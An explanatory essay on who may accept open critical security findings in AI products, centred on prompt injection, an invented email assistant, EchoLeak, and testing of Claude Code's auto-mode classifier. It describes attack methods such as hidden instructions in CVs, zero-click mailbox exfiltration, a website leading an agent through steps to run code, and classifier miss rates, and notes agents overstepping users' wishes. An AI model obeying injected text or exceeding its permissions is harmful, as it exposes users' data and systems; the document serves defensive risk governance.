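# Who may accept open critical security findings in AI systems, and when the launch must change instead

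## Findings, launches and the decision to accept a risk

Companies that build software usually have their own security team, a specialist firm or an independent tester look for weaknesses before release and list the findings. A finding is a specific security weakness that a reviewer, tester or outside researcher has documented. It stays open until someone fixes it or shows that it does not apply. Products often reach their launch date with open findings, and someone with enough authority must then decide whether to launch as planned, launch something smaller or wait.

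A company that launches as planned should have a risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision by a named person to operate with a known residual risk (the risk that remains with existing protections in place). Organisations have made such decisions about ordinary software for decades. AI products go through much the same procedure, but some of their weaknesses have no complete fix, and the procedure handles those badly.

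### From a finding to a decision

The procedure is simplest for an ordinary finding, such as a scan that detects a known vulnerability in a public web server, for which the vendor has already issued a patch. *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a fictional case in which criminals use such a vulnerability to install ransomware and the company loses its financial reporting system.

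The reviewer first rates the finding's severity, usually on a scale from low to critical. The severity determines the deadline for a fix. In the NIST example, the system owner allows 14 days for a critical vulnerability, 30 for high, 90 for medium and 120 for low.

Next the security team records the problem in a risk register, a table with one row per risk. The finding describes the software, and the row records what could happen because of it, how likely that is, and how much it would cost. For the ransomware case, Quinn and colleagues put the likelihood before any controls at 90% and the loss at $3.25 million to $4 million. Multiplying the two gives an exposure of roughly $2.9 million to $3.6 million. The planned response (patching, better backups, isolating the financial systems) costs $1.3 million to $1.9 million, less than the exposure, so it is easy to justify.

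Each row also lists a risk owner, who must make sure the response happens. For a product about to launch, this is often the product owner, who is responsible for what the product does and when it ships. Superiors usually judge a product owner on both.

Owning a risk does not automatically give someone the authority to accept it without further action. The NIST report leaves the exact levels of authority to each enterprise, but says that the owner of a low-impact system can generally approve its controls alone and that oversight usually increases with the size of the possible loss. One example in the report is a rule that sends any risk above $1 million to a more senior person, which it calls elevation. Under that rule, the ransomware risk would be elevated immediately. A risk can also get senior attention because of its age, for instance after more than two fiscal periods without adequate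 treatment.

### Four responses, and where a waiver fits

Whoever decides has four standard responses to a risk: reduce it, avoid it, transfer it or accept it. The literature often uses "mitigate" for "reduce", and some lists count sharing a risk separately from transferring it. NIST's everyday examples show the differences.

A company worries that a storm will bring down its overhead communications lines, which it rates as a 10% chance of losing $1.5 million. It first plans to transfer the risk by buying insurance for $150,000 a year, which equals the expected loss. After a manager asks for alternatives, it decides to reduce the risk by burying the lines for $250,000. Insurance would have repaid some of the money but would not have helped customers who could not get through. A manufacturer fears that an outsider could reach its production machines over a network and corrupt the goods. Its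 board avoids the risk by forbidding the activity that creates it, connecting those machines to other networks. In exchange, the company gives up remote maintenance.

The accepted risk in the same set is the theft of a computer from a reception area that is often unattended. The chance of theft is 75%, but the computer costs $2,000 and holds no confidential data. A named person signs a dated memo accepting the risk.

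That last case is easy because the loss falls within the company's risk tolerance, the amount of risk its leaders have said beforehand they will live with. Quinn and colleagues define acceptance as a response for risks inside that limit, as does the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a guide for public-sector teams that build or buy AI. On a strict reading, a company cannot accept a risk above the limit. Organisations often do so anyway, and according to the NIST report, when they do, somebody has raised the limit, at least temporarily, whether or not anyone said so.

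A team that launches with an open finding and a date for repairing it still carries the full risk until the repair is made. The NIST report tells private companies to record such a risk as accepted in the risk register, while US federal agencies may list it in a separate plan of future work. Doing nothing and recording nothing also counts as accepting the risk, and is the worst way to accept it. According to the report, many incidents became notorious because senior leaders did not know that managers below them were accepting serious risks.

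A waiver is also a form of risk acceptance. It is permission to launch or operate without meeting a stated requirement, and many security teams call it an exception. Suppose the rule says that nothing launches with an open critical finding, and a vice-president waives it for one product. The waiver changes neither the weakness nor the attacker's opportunity, so the company has agreed to operate with the risk. US government usage makes this link directly. The NIST glossary defines a *security authorization to operate* as a senior official's decision to authorise a federal system to run and to accept the risk explicitly. This "authorizing official" cannot authorise the system without accepting the risk.

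Waivers often come with conditions. A common one is a compensating control, a protection that reduces the risk of a weakness without removing the weakness. For example, if a server room's emergency exit has an alarm, people can still push through the door, but nearby staff will hear it. The control reduces the risk, and the person who signs the waiver accepts only the risk that remains.

Narrowing the launch scope avoids some of the risk. The scope is what a company releases, to whom, with which data, tools and permissions, and with which settings on by default. If a company ships without a feature that creates a risk, it has avoided that risk, as the manufacturer did with its machines, but the rest of the product still has risks of its own. This fits the UK toolkit's category of "limiting" exposure, which the toolkit describes as a blend of acceptance and avoidance. Someone must still accept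 the remaining risk, but it is smaller, and the reduction does not depend on anybody's estimate of how likely an attack is.

### Why reading text is dangerous for an agent

Most of this procedure was developed for weaknesses like the hole in the web server, where a patch exists or soon will. Prompt injection, an attack in which an AI system treats text it reads as instructions, has no patch available or coming soon.

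*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Schneier and Raghavan, compares prompt injection to a drive-through customer who orders a burger and also tells the worker to hand over the contents of the cash drawer. A human worker recognises that the second request is not an order for food. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, are much easier to fool this way.

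In the drive-through, the attacker talks to the worker directly. In the more troublesome, indirect variant, the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something that the system will later read. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

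In a December 2025 article, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, mainly warns security professionals that prompt injection is a different problem from SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor types database commands into an ordinary form field. In both attacks, data ends up working as a command. But a database engine distinguishes commands from data, so developers can prevent SQL injection by making the engine keep them apart. A language model has no such distinction. It receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the untrusted part, train the model to give it less weight, or filter out suspicious wording. All of these make a successful attack less likely, but none rules it out.

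It is unclear whether prompt injection can ever be fully fixed. Schneier and Raghavan call the problem unsolvable in their essay, but later say that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible. The later statement is more careful, and is close to David C's view that a full fix may never come. The difference hardly matters for a launch decision, since no full fix is available now. David C says the people who own the risk need to know that prompt injection will remain a residual risk whatever product they buy against it, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

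The harm an injected instruction can cause depends on what the system can do. A chatbot that follows one may give a wrong or embarrassing answer. An agent, which is an AI system that can also act through tools, such as by sending mail or running code, may carry the instruction out. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Two products with the same underlying weakness can therefore carry very different risks, and the people who choose an agent's tools and permissions largely determine how severe the weakness is.

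### The builder and the deployer

Those people may work for different organisations, since one company builds an AI product and another organisation deploys it for its staff or customers. Each has someone who acts as product owner. The builder's product owner decides what to sell and when. At the deploying organisation, the product owner may be a head of IT or a department manager, who decides whether to use the product, for which people and on which data.

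*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, reflects this split. Its design advice is chiefly for developers, and its deployment advice is for vendors and operators. It recommends that operators give an agent little access at first, widen that access in phases, and state in their policies who owns the risk. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would keep agents out of most work mailboxes.

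The builder can change the product but does not know what its customers keep in their mail. The deployer knows that, or should, and can withhold access, but it cannot repair the software and can only weigh a weakness that somebody has told it about.

### The email assistant

In this invented example, a company is about to release an email assistant that other organisations will buy for their employees. The assistant is an agent that reads incoming mail and can send messages on the user's behalf. Two weeks before launch, a reviewer shows that a message from an outsider can make the assistant send that outsider the contents of the user's mailbox. The attack works once the assistant reads the message, even if the user never opens it. The reviewer rates the finding critical.

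A close real counterpart is EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers at Aim Security described in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that attackers could have obtained sensitive data without any action by the user, and that Microsoft classified the flaw as critical. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that customers needed to do nothing further.

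In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recognises a familiar and dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a channel through which data can leave. The invented assistant has all three because of what it is for. Willison also notes that Aim had reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, about five months before the public account. Copilot was already in use by then, whereas the makers of the invented assistant have learned of the problem before launch and can still decide what to release.

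The product owner offers to sign for the risk, and may do so in good faith. Perhaps sales staff have promised customers a date, a filter already catches the reviewer's original message, and the engineers say, correctly, that no competitor has a complete fix either. The owner knows the product better than anyone and, unlike in many organisations, is willing to put their name to the decision.

The company could also choose any of the other responses. The engineers could add more filters, which would reduce the risk by an amount that is hard to measure. Insurance might cover part of the company's costs, but it would not recover leaked mail. The company could hold the launch, or limit it to an assistant that reads and summarises mail but cannot send any, provided that the reviewer finds no other way for the data to get out.

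The offer raises two questions, whether the product owner may sign and whether anyone should. The first depends on the authority the company has given the role, and on whether someone whose success depends on the launch date should judge the risk of keeping it. As for the second, the mailboxes belong to other organisations and the letters in them come from people who have never heard of the product, so most of the loss would fall on people outside the company. If the product owner may not sign, the company can ask someone more senior, but a more senior signature will not make the assistant any less likely to leak the mailbox.

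## Why critical findings in AI systems stay open

The makers of the email assistant would not need anyone's signature if they could fix the weakness in the two weeks before launch. They might well manage that with ordinary software. A "critical" rating describes what an attacker could do with a weakness, not how hard it is to fix, so a critical finding may take a day to fix or may be an unsolved research problem.

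### How Microsoft rates an AI finding

Microsoft publishes a severity scale specifically for AI systems, which its security staff use to rate the reports they receive. Microsoft sorts weaknesses by whether they let an attacker manipulate a single answer, tamper with a model during training, or deduce secret information from a model's answers. The ratings, from most to least severe, are critical, important, moderate and low.

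| Category | Weakness | What the rating depends on | Possible ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating an answer | Prompt injection, or inputs altered to make the model err | What the attacker gains, and whether the victim has to do anything | Critical or important; a content issue if only the output changes |
| Tampering in training | Poisoned training data or a poisoned model | Whom the model's output affects | Critical if it affects other users, low if only the attacker |
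| Deducing secrets | Copying the model itself | How confidential the model is | Critical, important or low |
| Deducing secrets | Reconstructing training records or a person's attributes | How confidential the data are | Important, moderate or low |
| Deducing secrets | Learning whether a record was in the training data, or what the data are like overall | How confidential the data are | Moderate or low |
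| Deducing secrets | Extracting another user's inputs | How confidential the inputs are | Important or low |
| Deducing secrets | Extracting the developer's standing instructions | Nothing | Not in scope |

Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click at least once, the rating drops to important. If the attacker can only influence the text the model produces, Microsoft treats the problem as a content issue and assesses it separately.

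The reviewer of the email assistant was right to rate the finding critical on this scale, because an outsider obtains the contents of the mailbox without the user even opening the message. If the attack worked only after the user clicked a link in the assistant's summary, the finding would be rated important. A message that made the assistant misreport a supplier's bank details would probably count as a content issue, although a customer who paid the wrong account as a result might dispute that rating.

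Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is, but its severity scale doesn't cover how many people the attack could hurt or whether a fix exists. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the Microsoft post that introduced the scale, also excludes manipulated answers that only the attacker sees. That exclusion makes sense, since someone who tricks a chatbot into insulting them has harmed nobody else.

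### Weaknesses that a patch closes, and one that it does not

Many serious findings in AI products are ordinary bugs. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads, writes and runs code on a developer's computer. Researchers at Noma Labs found that a malicious file opened in the desktop version's preview pane could send the developer's passwords and keys to an attacker. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10. The researchers bypassed the first patch, but a later, more thorough one fixed the flaw. The bug was in the code that displays files, so programmers could find it and test the fix.

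Such bugs can also stay open, but only if the vendor doesn't fix them. The security firm AIR found that four coding agents did not properly check whether an installed plugin was still the reviewed version. AIR told all four vendors in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (September 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had patched their agents, Microsoft had not, and Google had retired its agent instead of patching it, which leaves existing copies exposed.

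Prompt injection stays open even when the vendor works to fix it. In a paper that Willison discusses on his weblog, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied the labels meant to identify the source of each passage a model reads. They found that models seem to rely more on a passage's style than on its label, so an attacker who imitates a model's reasoning style can make it treat a forged passage as its own thinking.

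Better training makes these attacks succeed less often. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an email agent a secret to guard and invited strangers to extract it by email. Willison reports that they made 6,000 attempts and none worked, although the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since superseded. This is the closest there is to a public test of the invented email assistant, and its product owner could fairly cite it. But Irarrázaval had told the agent never to run commands or send data because an email asked it to. A commercial assistant can't follow such a simple rule, because its job is to act on email. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

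Developers can close one route for good by removing a capability. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul got the Claude chatbot to leak a user's name, home city and employer through the sequence of links it followed on a hostile site. Anthropic responded by stopping Claude's web tool from following links it found on fetched pages. The model may be as easy to trick as before, but it can no longer send data out that way. Developers who keep the capability have to rely on defences that work most of the time. Microsoft did this with Copilot for Word, where a weakness still had no complete mitigation after 144 days.

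### How Anthropic tested auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is an unusually well-documented defence of this kind. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, approves or blocks the commands that the user would be asked to approve in manual mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers. A probe scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack. The classifier then checks each risky action before the agent carries it out. It receives only the user's messages and the proposed actions, so neither a hostile web page nor the agent's own arguments can influence it directly.

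Anthropic had to decide how strict the classifier should be. A fast first filter alone missed 6.6% of a set of harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second check of whatever the filter flagged cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions missed to 17%. The 17% is a rough figure because the harmful set contained only 52 real cases, mostly of an agent overstepping its user's wishes without any attacker. Anthropic shipped the two stages together and accepted the residual risk because the stricter option, the first filter alone, would have interrupted too much legitimate work.

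Auto mode began as a research preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to turning off permission checks altogether. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October the company announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

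One study tested how well people review commands. A research vendor paid 1,053 developers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 developers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The developers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

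Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the developers refused only six of those. Adding a human reviewer behind the classifier would therefore have caught about one in twenty of its misses. People may take more care with their own code than with a vendor's test project, but Anthropic's usage data gives little reason for optimism, since real users approve 97% of requests. (Most of those are presumably harmless.)

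These results expose a weakness in Microsoft's rule about clicks. If the engineers made the email assistant ask for confirmation before sending anything, the attack would need a click from the user, and the finding would drop from critical to important. But if users refused as rarely as these developers did, the attack would still work more than eight times in ten.

Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test how its models handle deliberate attacks. The firm ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of its coding agent Codex, though OpenAI released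 a new version of that mode shortly before Anthropic published the results.

The zero is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how much auto mode's classifier adds, because the newer Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. With auto mode off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. The attacks were also somewhat outdated, because the testers had tuned them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

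Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a harder test of the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier against the attacks it had missed. Across the attacks that Apollo had shared and a set that it had kept back, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, so the repair reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in everyday use, because Apollo built the attacks to find failures.

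### What 720 failed attacks can prove

A success rate of zero in a test does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose every attempt has the same unknown chance p of working, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 720 fail is then (1 − p)^720. If p were about 0.4%, that would happen only 5% of the time, and if p were larger it would happen even less often. So 0.4% is the 95% upper bound: a higher rate would be hard to square with the result. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.)

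Treating the runs as independent is generous, because running one scenario ten times mostly shows how consistently the model handles that scenario. If the ten runs nearly always end the same way, the test effectively has 72 observations instead of 720, and the upper bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or about 4%. The correct bound lies between this one and the one that assumes independence, depending on how much repeated runs vary.

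Even the lower figure, 0.4% per attempt, is worrying for a product that strangers can write to. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.996^1000, or about 98%. An attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after 173 attempts, or after only 17 if the rate is 4%. For the email assistant, 1,000 attempts could be one message to each employee of a single customer.

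These rates are upper bounds, and the real ones may be far lower. If the attempts were again independent, the 6,000 failed emails to Irarrázaval's agent would put the upper bound at 0.05%, and 1,000 messages would then have at most a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that each of those messages succeeds or fails independently of the others. Resending an attack that fails for the same reason on every copy of the product gains nothing, but an attack that works on one copy may work on most of them.

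These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. An attacker who studies the product, watches what fails and tries something else is making a different kind of attempt, so 720 failed attacks, or even 720,000, do not bound that attacker's chance of success.

### Rehberger's attack

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi, tested the zero against an attack built for the purpose. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), published twelve days after auto mode became the default, he asked Claude Code to summarise a website that he controlled. The site led the agent through a series of steps that each looked harmless, and the agent executed his code in 60% to 80% of runs. Rehberger had planned for the agent to refuse the one program that looked openly suspicious, which it did.

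According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger tested three variants five times each. Each variant succeeded in three or four of its five runs (60% or 80%), for a total of ten or eleven successes in 15. With so few runs, four successes in five are compatible, at the 95% level, with any true rate from about 28% to 99%. But even 28% is far above 4%, and chance cannot explain the gap between his result and Trajectory Labs' zero. Trajectory Labs measured how a fixed collection of attacks performs on average, whereas Rehberger looked for one attack that works, as a criminal would.

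Readers soon disputed whether this was prompt injection. Willison first described it as an attack on auto mode's protection against prompt injection. He then accepted a commenter's objection that the model never follows malicious instructions from the website, and proposed calling it a "confused environment" attack, in which the agent's environment produces the exploit. Rehberger's page description calls it indirect prompt injection. The commenter is right under the narrow definition, which requires the model to treat text as instructions.

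The label matters for the zero-success claim, which was about prompt injection. Under that definition, Rehberger's result does not contradict the claim. The label matters much less for a launch decision, because a stranger's code ran on the user's computer after the user asked for a summary. A company that had tested only for injected instructions would have missed this.

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic. Xakep's Russian-language article *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026) says that the company closed the report as "Informative" and said the system was working as intended. The Next Web quotes Rehberger's paraphrase of Anthropic's position, which is that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Rehberger agrees that the classifier is not a security boundary and wants users to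 isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, restrict its network access and monitor what it does.

Other researchers have since had similar success with attacks that are clearly prompt injection. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that instructions scattered through a software library could lead both Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's equivalent to run an attacker's code. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* described an instruction file aimed at Codex that the firm Forever Security had found planted on a customer's computer. Codex ran the attacker's software in more than 90% of the firm's tests. The firm's researchers found Claude much harder to fool, but a different file they wrote for Claude Code still succeeded about half the time.

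### What vendors exclude from their policies

Anthropic is not unusual in treating some AI weaknesses as outside what it promises to fix. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outside researchers. They took the vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for public policies on reporting weaknesses or paying rewards for them. They found 168 policies or contact pages, and 96 vendors with no reporting channel. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI weaknesses. They sorted the relevant passages by theme, checked that two people sorted a sample of 100 similarly, and used archived pages to trace changes up to August 2025.

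Vendors readily accept reports of familiar kinds of harm. Nine policies covered unauthorised access to data in AI systems and none excluded it. Ten policies covered prompt injection and four excluded it. Three accepted reports of jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to break its safety rules, and eight refused them. One accepted reports of hallucination, a model's invention of false statements, and six refused them. The counts are small because few policies mention any one weakness.

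The stated reasons for refusing vary a lot in quality. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five wanted attacks that a tester could reproduce, four called the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session, and Microsoft excludes harm to the attacker alone for much the same reason.

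Reproducibility is a poor test for weaknesses that an attack exploits only occasionally. If an attack works once in 250 attempts, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 4% chance of seeing it succeed and may well close the report as unreproducible. But a criminal who sends it to 1,000 mailboxes will probably get into at least one.

A vendor may still address a problem that its policy excludes. Some policies, including OpenAI's, exclude AI reports from rewards but give another address for them, and the coding company Cursor has patched a prompt injection weakness although its policy doesn't mention AI. Still, Piao and colleagues conclude from the statements of OpenAI and Google that vendors seem to be shipping products they say they can never fix directly. They also offer a more hopeful reading, in which safeguards improve as researchers keep breaking them.

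### When "intended behaviour" is a fair answer

A vendor that closes a finding as intended behaviour is saying that the product worked as designed. That can be true even if nobody has decided to accept the resulting harm.

Some findings stay open because there is no security weakness to accept. A vendor can reasonably decline to treat a jailbreak as a security weakness if it produces rude text that only the person who asked for it will see. The vendor can also reasonably decline if it never claimed that the feature would stop the attack, told users that it wouldn't before they relied on it, and gave them something else that does.

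Anthropic's reply to Rehberger meets part of that standard. Its engineers had published the 17% miss rate and warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems. The August announcement also says that auto mode does not eliminate risk. Crosley defends the company on these grounds in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, arguing that its answer is correct and that most users misunderstood what auto mode does.

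The company had helped to create that impression, though. It opened its announcement by saying that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review, and it reported that no injection attack had succeeded. Willison quotes one Anthropic employee as saying that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and another as joking that the post should have claimed to defeat the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. More importantly, auto mode is now the default for new users, while isolation takes work to configure. Because auto mode determines whether a stranger's code runs, it is hard to call it a mere convenience.

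Making auto mode the default may still have been right. Anthropic's comparison with human reviewers is strong evidence that most users are safer with auto mode than with approval requests they barely read. But the comparison shows only that the new risk is smaller than the old one, and someone still had to decide that the remaining risk was tolerable. Perhaps a named person at Anthropic made that decision and signed a record of it. If not, calling the behavior "working as designed" meant accepting the risk without recording the decision.

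The coding platform GitHub handles this better. In one of the policies that Piao and colleagues quote, it says it accepts a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability. Readers can then see that GitHub made a judgement, even if they disagree with it.

The makers of the email assistant could also call their finding intended behaviour, because they built the assistant to read incoming mail and send mail, and each step of the leak uses only those permissions. Closing the finding on that ground would remove it, its owner and any review date from the risk register, and the organisations buying the product might never hear of it. If the team considers the behaviour acceptable, it can record in the register that an outsider can sometimes obtain the contents of a customer's mailbox, and find someone with the authority to accept that risk who is willing to sign for it.

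## Who may sign for a security risk inside an organisation

The product owner of the email assistant is willing to sign, but a risk acceptance is valid only if it is signed by the accepting authority, the person or body the company has chosen for that role. Most organisations that publish their rules give that authority to someone other than the product owner, at least for serious findings, though several leave the product owner considerable influence.

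### How US agencies divide the work

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out who does what when a US agency puts a computer system into use. Federal agencies must follow it, and companies may choose to. The three roles that matter most here are the system owner, the control assessor and the authorizing official.

The system owner is responsible for a system from its purchase or development until its disposal. NIST notes that some organisations call this person the program manager or business owner, and the job is close to a product owner's. The owner looks after the needs of the system's users and fixes as many weaknesses as possible before asking for approval.

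The control assessor tests whether the system's protections work. If the owner repairs a protection, the assessor tests it again and adds the new result to the report. The assessor also keeps the original result, so later readers can see what was wrong and what the owner fixed.

The owner then sends a package to the authorizing official, who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The package contains the security and privacy plans, the assessor's reports and a schedule of remaining repairs. If the system processes personal information, the privacy chief reviews the package first. The authorizing official consults the agency's senior risk official and signs a decision to authorise the system or not. The decision sets conditions that the owner must follow and normally an expiry date, although an agency with good enough monitoring can replace the date with regular reviews.

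Under NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024), only the authorizing official can accept the risk and sign the decision, and the official can't delegate either task. A designated representative may analyse the package and work with the owner on repairs. The agency's head of information security may serve as that representative or as an assessor, and advises the official on whether the risk is acceptable, but can't accept it in any of these roles.

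The system owner cannot sign for the risk either, because the same person may not both own a system and authorise it. In its FAQ on the framework, NIST (2021) explains that separating the two roles removes a potential conflict of interest. If the email assistant were a federal system, its product owner's offer to sign would have no effect, however minor the finding.

An authorizing official can authorise a system, refuse it, or authorise it for a short period so that staff can test it in real use while they add protections, though NIST does not allow interim authorisations. Several officials can authorise a system jointly, and their authorisation lasts only as long as they agree. An official can also withdraw an authorisation if the risk grows or the owner breaks the conditions. Refusing to authorise a system that is already running stops all activity on it. A new vulnerability can prompt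 a fresh review, and so can a change of authorizing official, presumably because the new official should examine the existing risks before accepting them.

The owner's role is not fully separate from the official's. The NIST crosswalk lists choosing the assessors and determining which findings would do the organisation no harm as tasks for the system owner or information owner. The authorizing official sets how independent the assessors must be and decides which findings need immediate action. Still, an owner who has already labelled a finding harmless has some influence over how closely the official looks at it.

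The authorising official may have an interest in the outcome too. NIST's control CA-6, reproduced by CSF Tools, requires an agency to authorise each system before using it. According to its guidance, authorising officials either oversee the system's budget or are responsible for the work the system supports. An official responsible for that work also wants the system running. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the authorising official is the chief information officer, whose responsibilities extend well beyond any one system.

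### Who settles a dispute at Microsoft

Companies don't have to separate the roles so strictly, and Microsoft's older process relied on negotiation. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a 2012 guide, covers the release stage of the Security Development Lifecycle, the company's security requirements for building software. Microsoft cautions that it does not follow the guide exactly for every product.

Before release, the security team assigned to a project does a final security review with the product team's help. The reviewers recheck the ways an attacker might approach the product, the security bugs that the team has postponed or rejected, and the results of automated tools. Microsoft recommends starting four to six weeks before release because the team may have to change code. The makers of the email assistant had only two weeks left, which was too late to follow that recommendation.

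The review can end in three ways. The project passes if the team corrects every issue the reviewers found. It passes with exceptions if the product team and the security advisor, who is a member of the security staff, reach an acceptable compromise on the requirements the team couldn't meet. The team then logs the unresolved issues and corrects them in the next release. If the two sides can't agree, the advisor can't approve the project and the company can't release it. The team must then fix what it can or take the dispute to higher management.

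This last rule matters because the launch waits while people argue, which gives a product owner at Microsoft good reason to settle quickly. If a company launches on schedule unless somebody stops the launch, a product owner can win the argument by letting it drag on.

The advisor and the product team write the report to management together, describing the risk and the reason the team can't comply, typically a business reason. The report usually goes to the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy across the company. Microsoft's guide does not specify whose view prevails if the two executives disagree.

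The guide also seems inconsistent. It says that no release can pass the review with a known vulnerability, even one rated low. But it also lets the advisor grant exceptions if the overall risk is tolerable, and it has teams log unaddressed security issues and fix them in the next release. Perhaps the exceptions were meant for procedural requirements, such as running a particular testing tool, while a known vulnerability always needed a repair or a decision from higher management. But the provision for unaddressed issues fits this reading badly and suggests that Microsoft expected some products to ship with known weaknesses. A ban that covers even low-rated findings is very hard to keep, and once a company starts making exceptions, nobody can tell from the ban which findings block a launch.

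### Exceptions that expire

Microsoft's current guidance for software makers, *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, says that it isn't reasonable to expect full compliance with security policies all the time, partly because raising a standard puts some teams in breach of it immediately.

A team that can't comply in time must ask for a temporary exception. It must give its reasons, any short-term actions that would reduce the risk, a remediation plan and an expiry date. The level of management that reviews the request depends on the severity of the risk, much as it does for weapon hazards in the US military. If the exception expires before the team has fixed the problem, the approval process starts again. Managers also review the exception if the risk changes.

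This moves the decision from a security advisor, as in the 2012 process, to a manager. Microsoft lets each organisation decide which level of management can approve exceptions at each severity. A company could therefore let product owners approve exceptions for low-severity findings and still follow the advice.

Microsoft advises companies to set a "bug bar", a severity threshold above which teams must fix every known vulnerability within a set time, and never to relax it. This is compatible with temporary exceptions, because an exception records that one team has missed the standard for now and doesn't lower it for everyone. For prompt injection, however, nobody can honestly write a plan that ends in a complete fix. The weakness will still be there when the exception expires, and managers will have to either renew the exception or require a change to the product, a decision they could avoid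 if the exception had no end date.

GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, publishes its own *Security and Technology Policy Exception Process*. It covers exceptions to the company's internal policies in general, such as when a team wants to use a technology that the company doesn't centrally support. Although it isn't specifically a launch procedure, its division of authority would work for launches.

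Depending on its type, a request first needs approval from either the head of the requester's department or the people who maintain the policy. The team that owns the policy then reviews the request, and compliance staff check whether it would affect the company's other obligations. The policy owner checks that the requester has documented suitable compensating controls, then records a final decision. Usually, then, the requester's department can stop an exception but can't grant one. Each exception has an expiry date, and extending it requires a new request and new approval.

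The business side can appeal a decision at GitLab. The company's lawyers write an opinion on the risks to the company, and the chief executive and chief financial officer decide. Both see far more of the company than a product owner does, though neither is likely to be a security specialist. GitLab describes no equivalent appeal for a security engineer who thinks the policy owner has been too lenient.

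### Deployment decisions at OpenAI

AI laboratories have additional rules, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for models that might enable very serious harm. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the group may recommend approving a deployment, evaluating the model further or strengthening its protections, but that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The company's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) describes a Safety and Security Committee of the board that oversees major model releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved.

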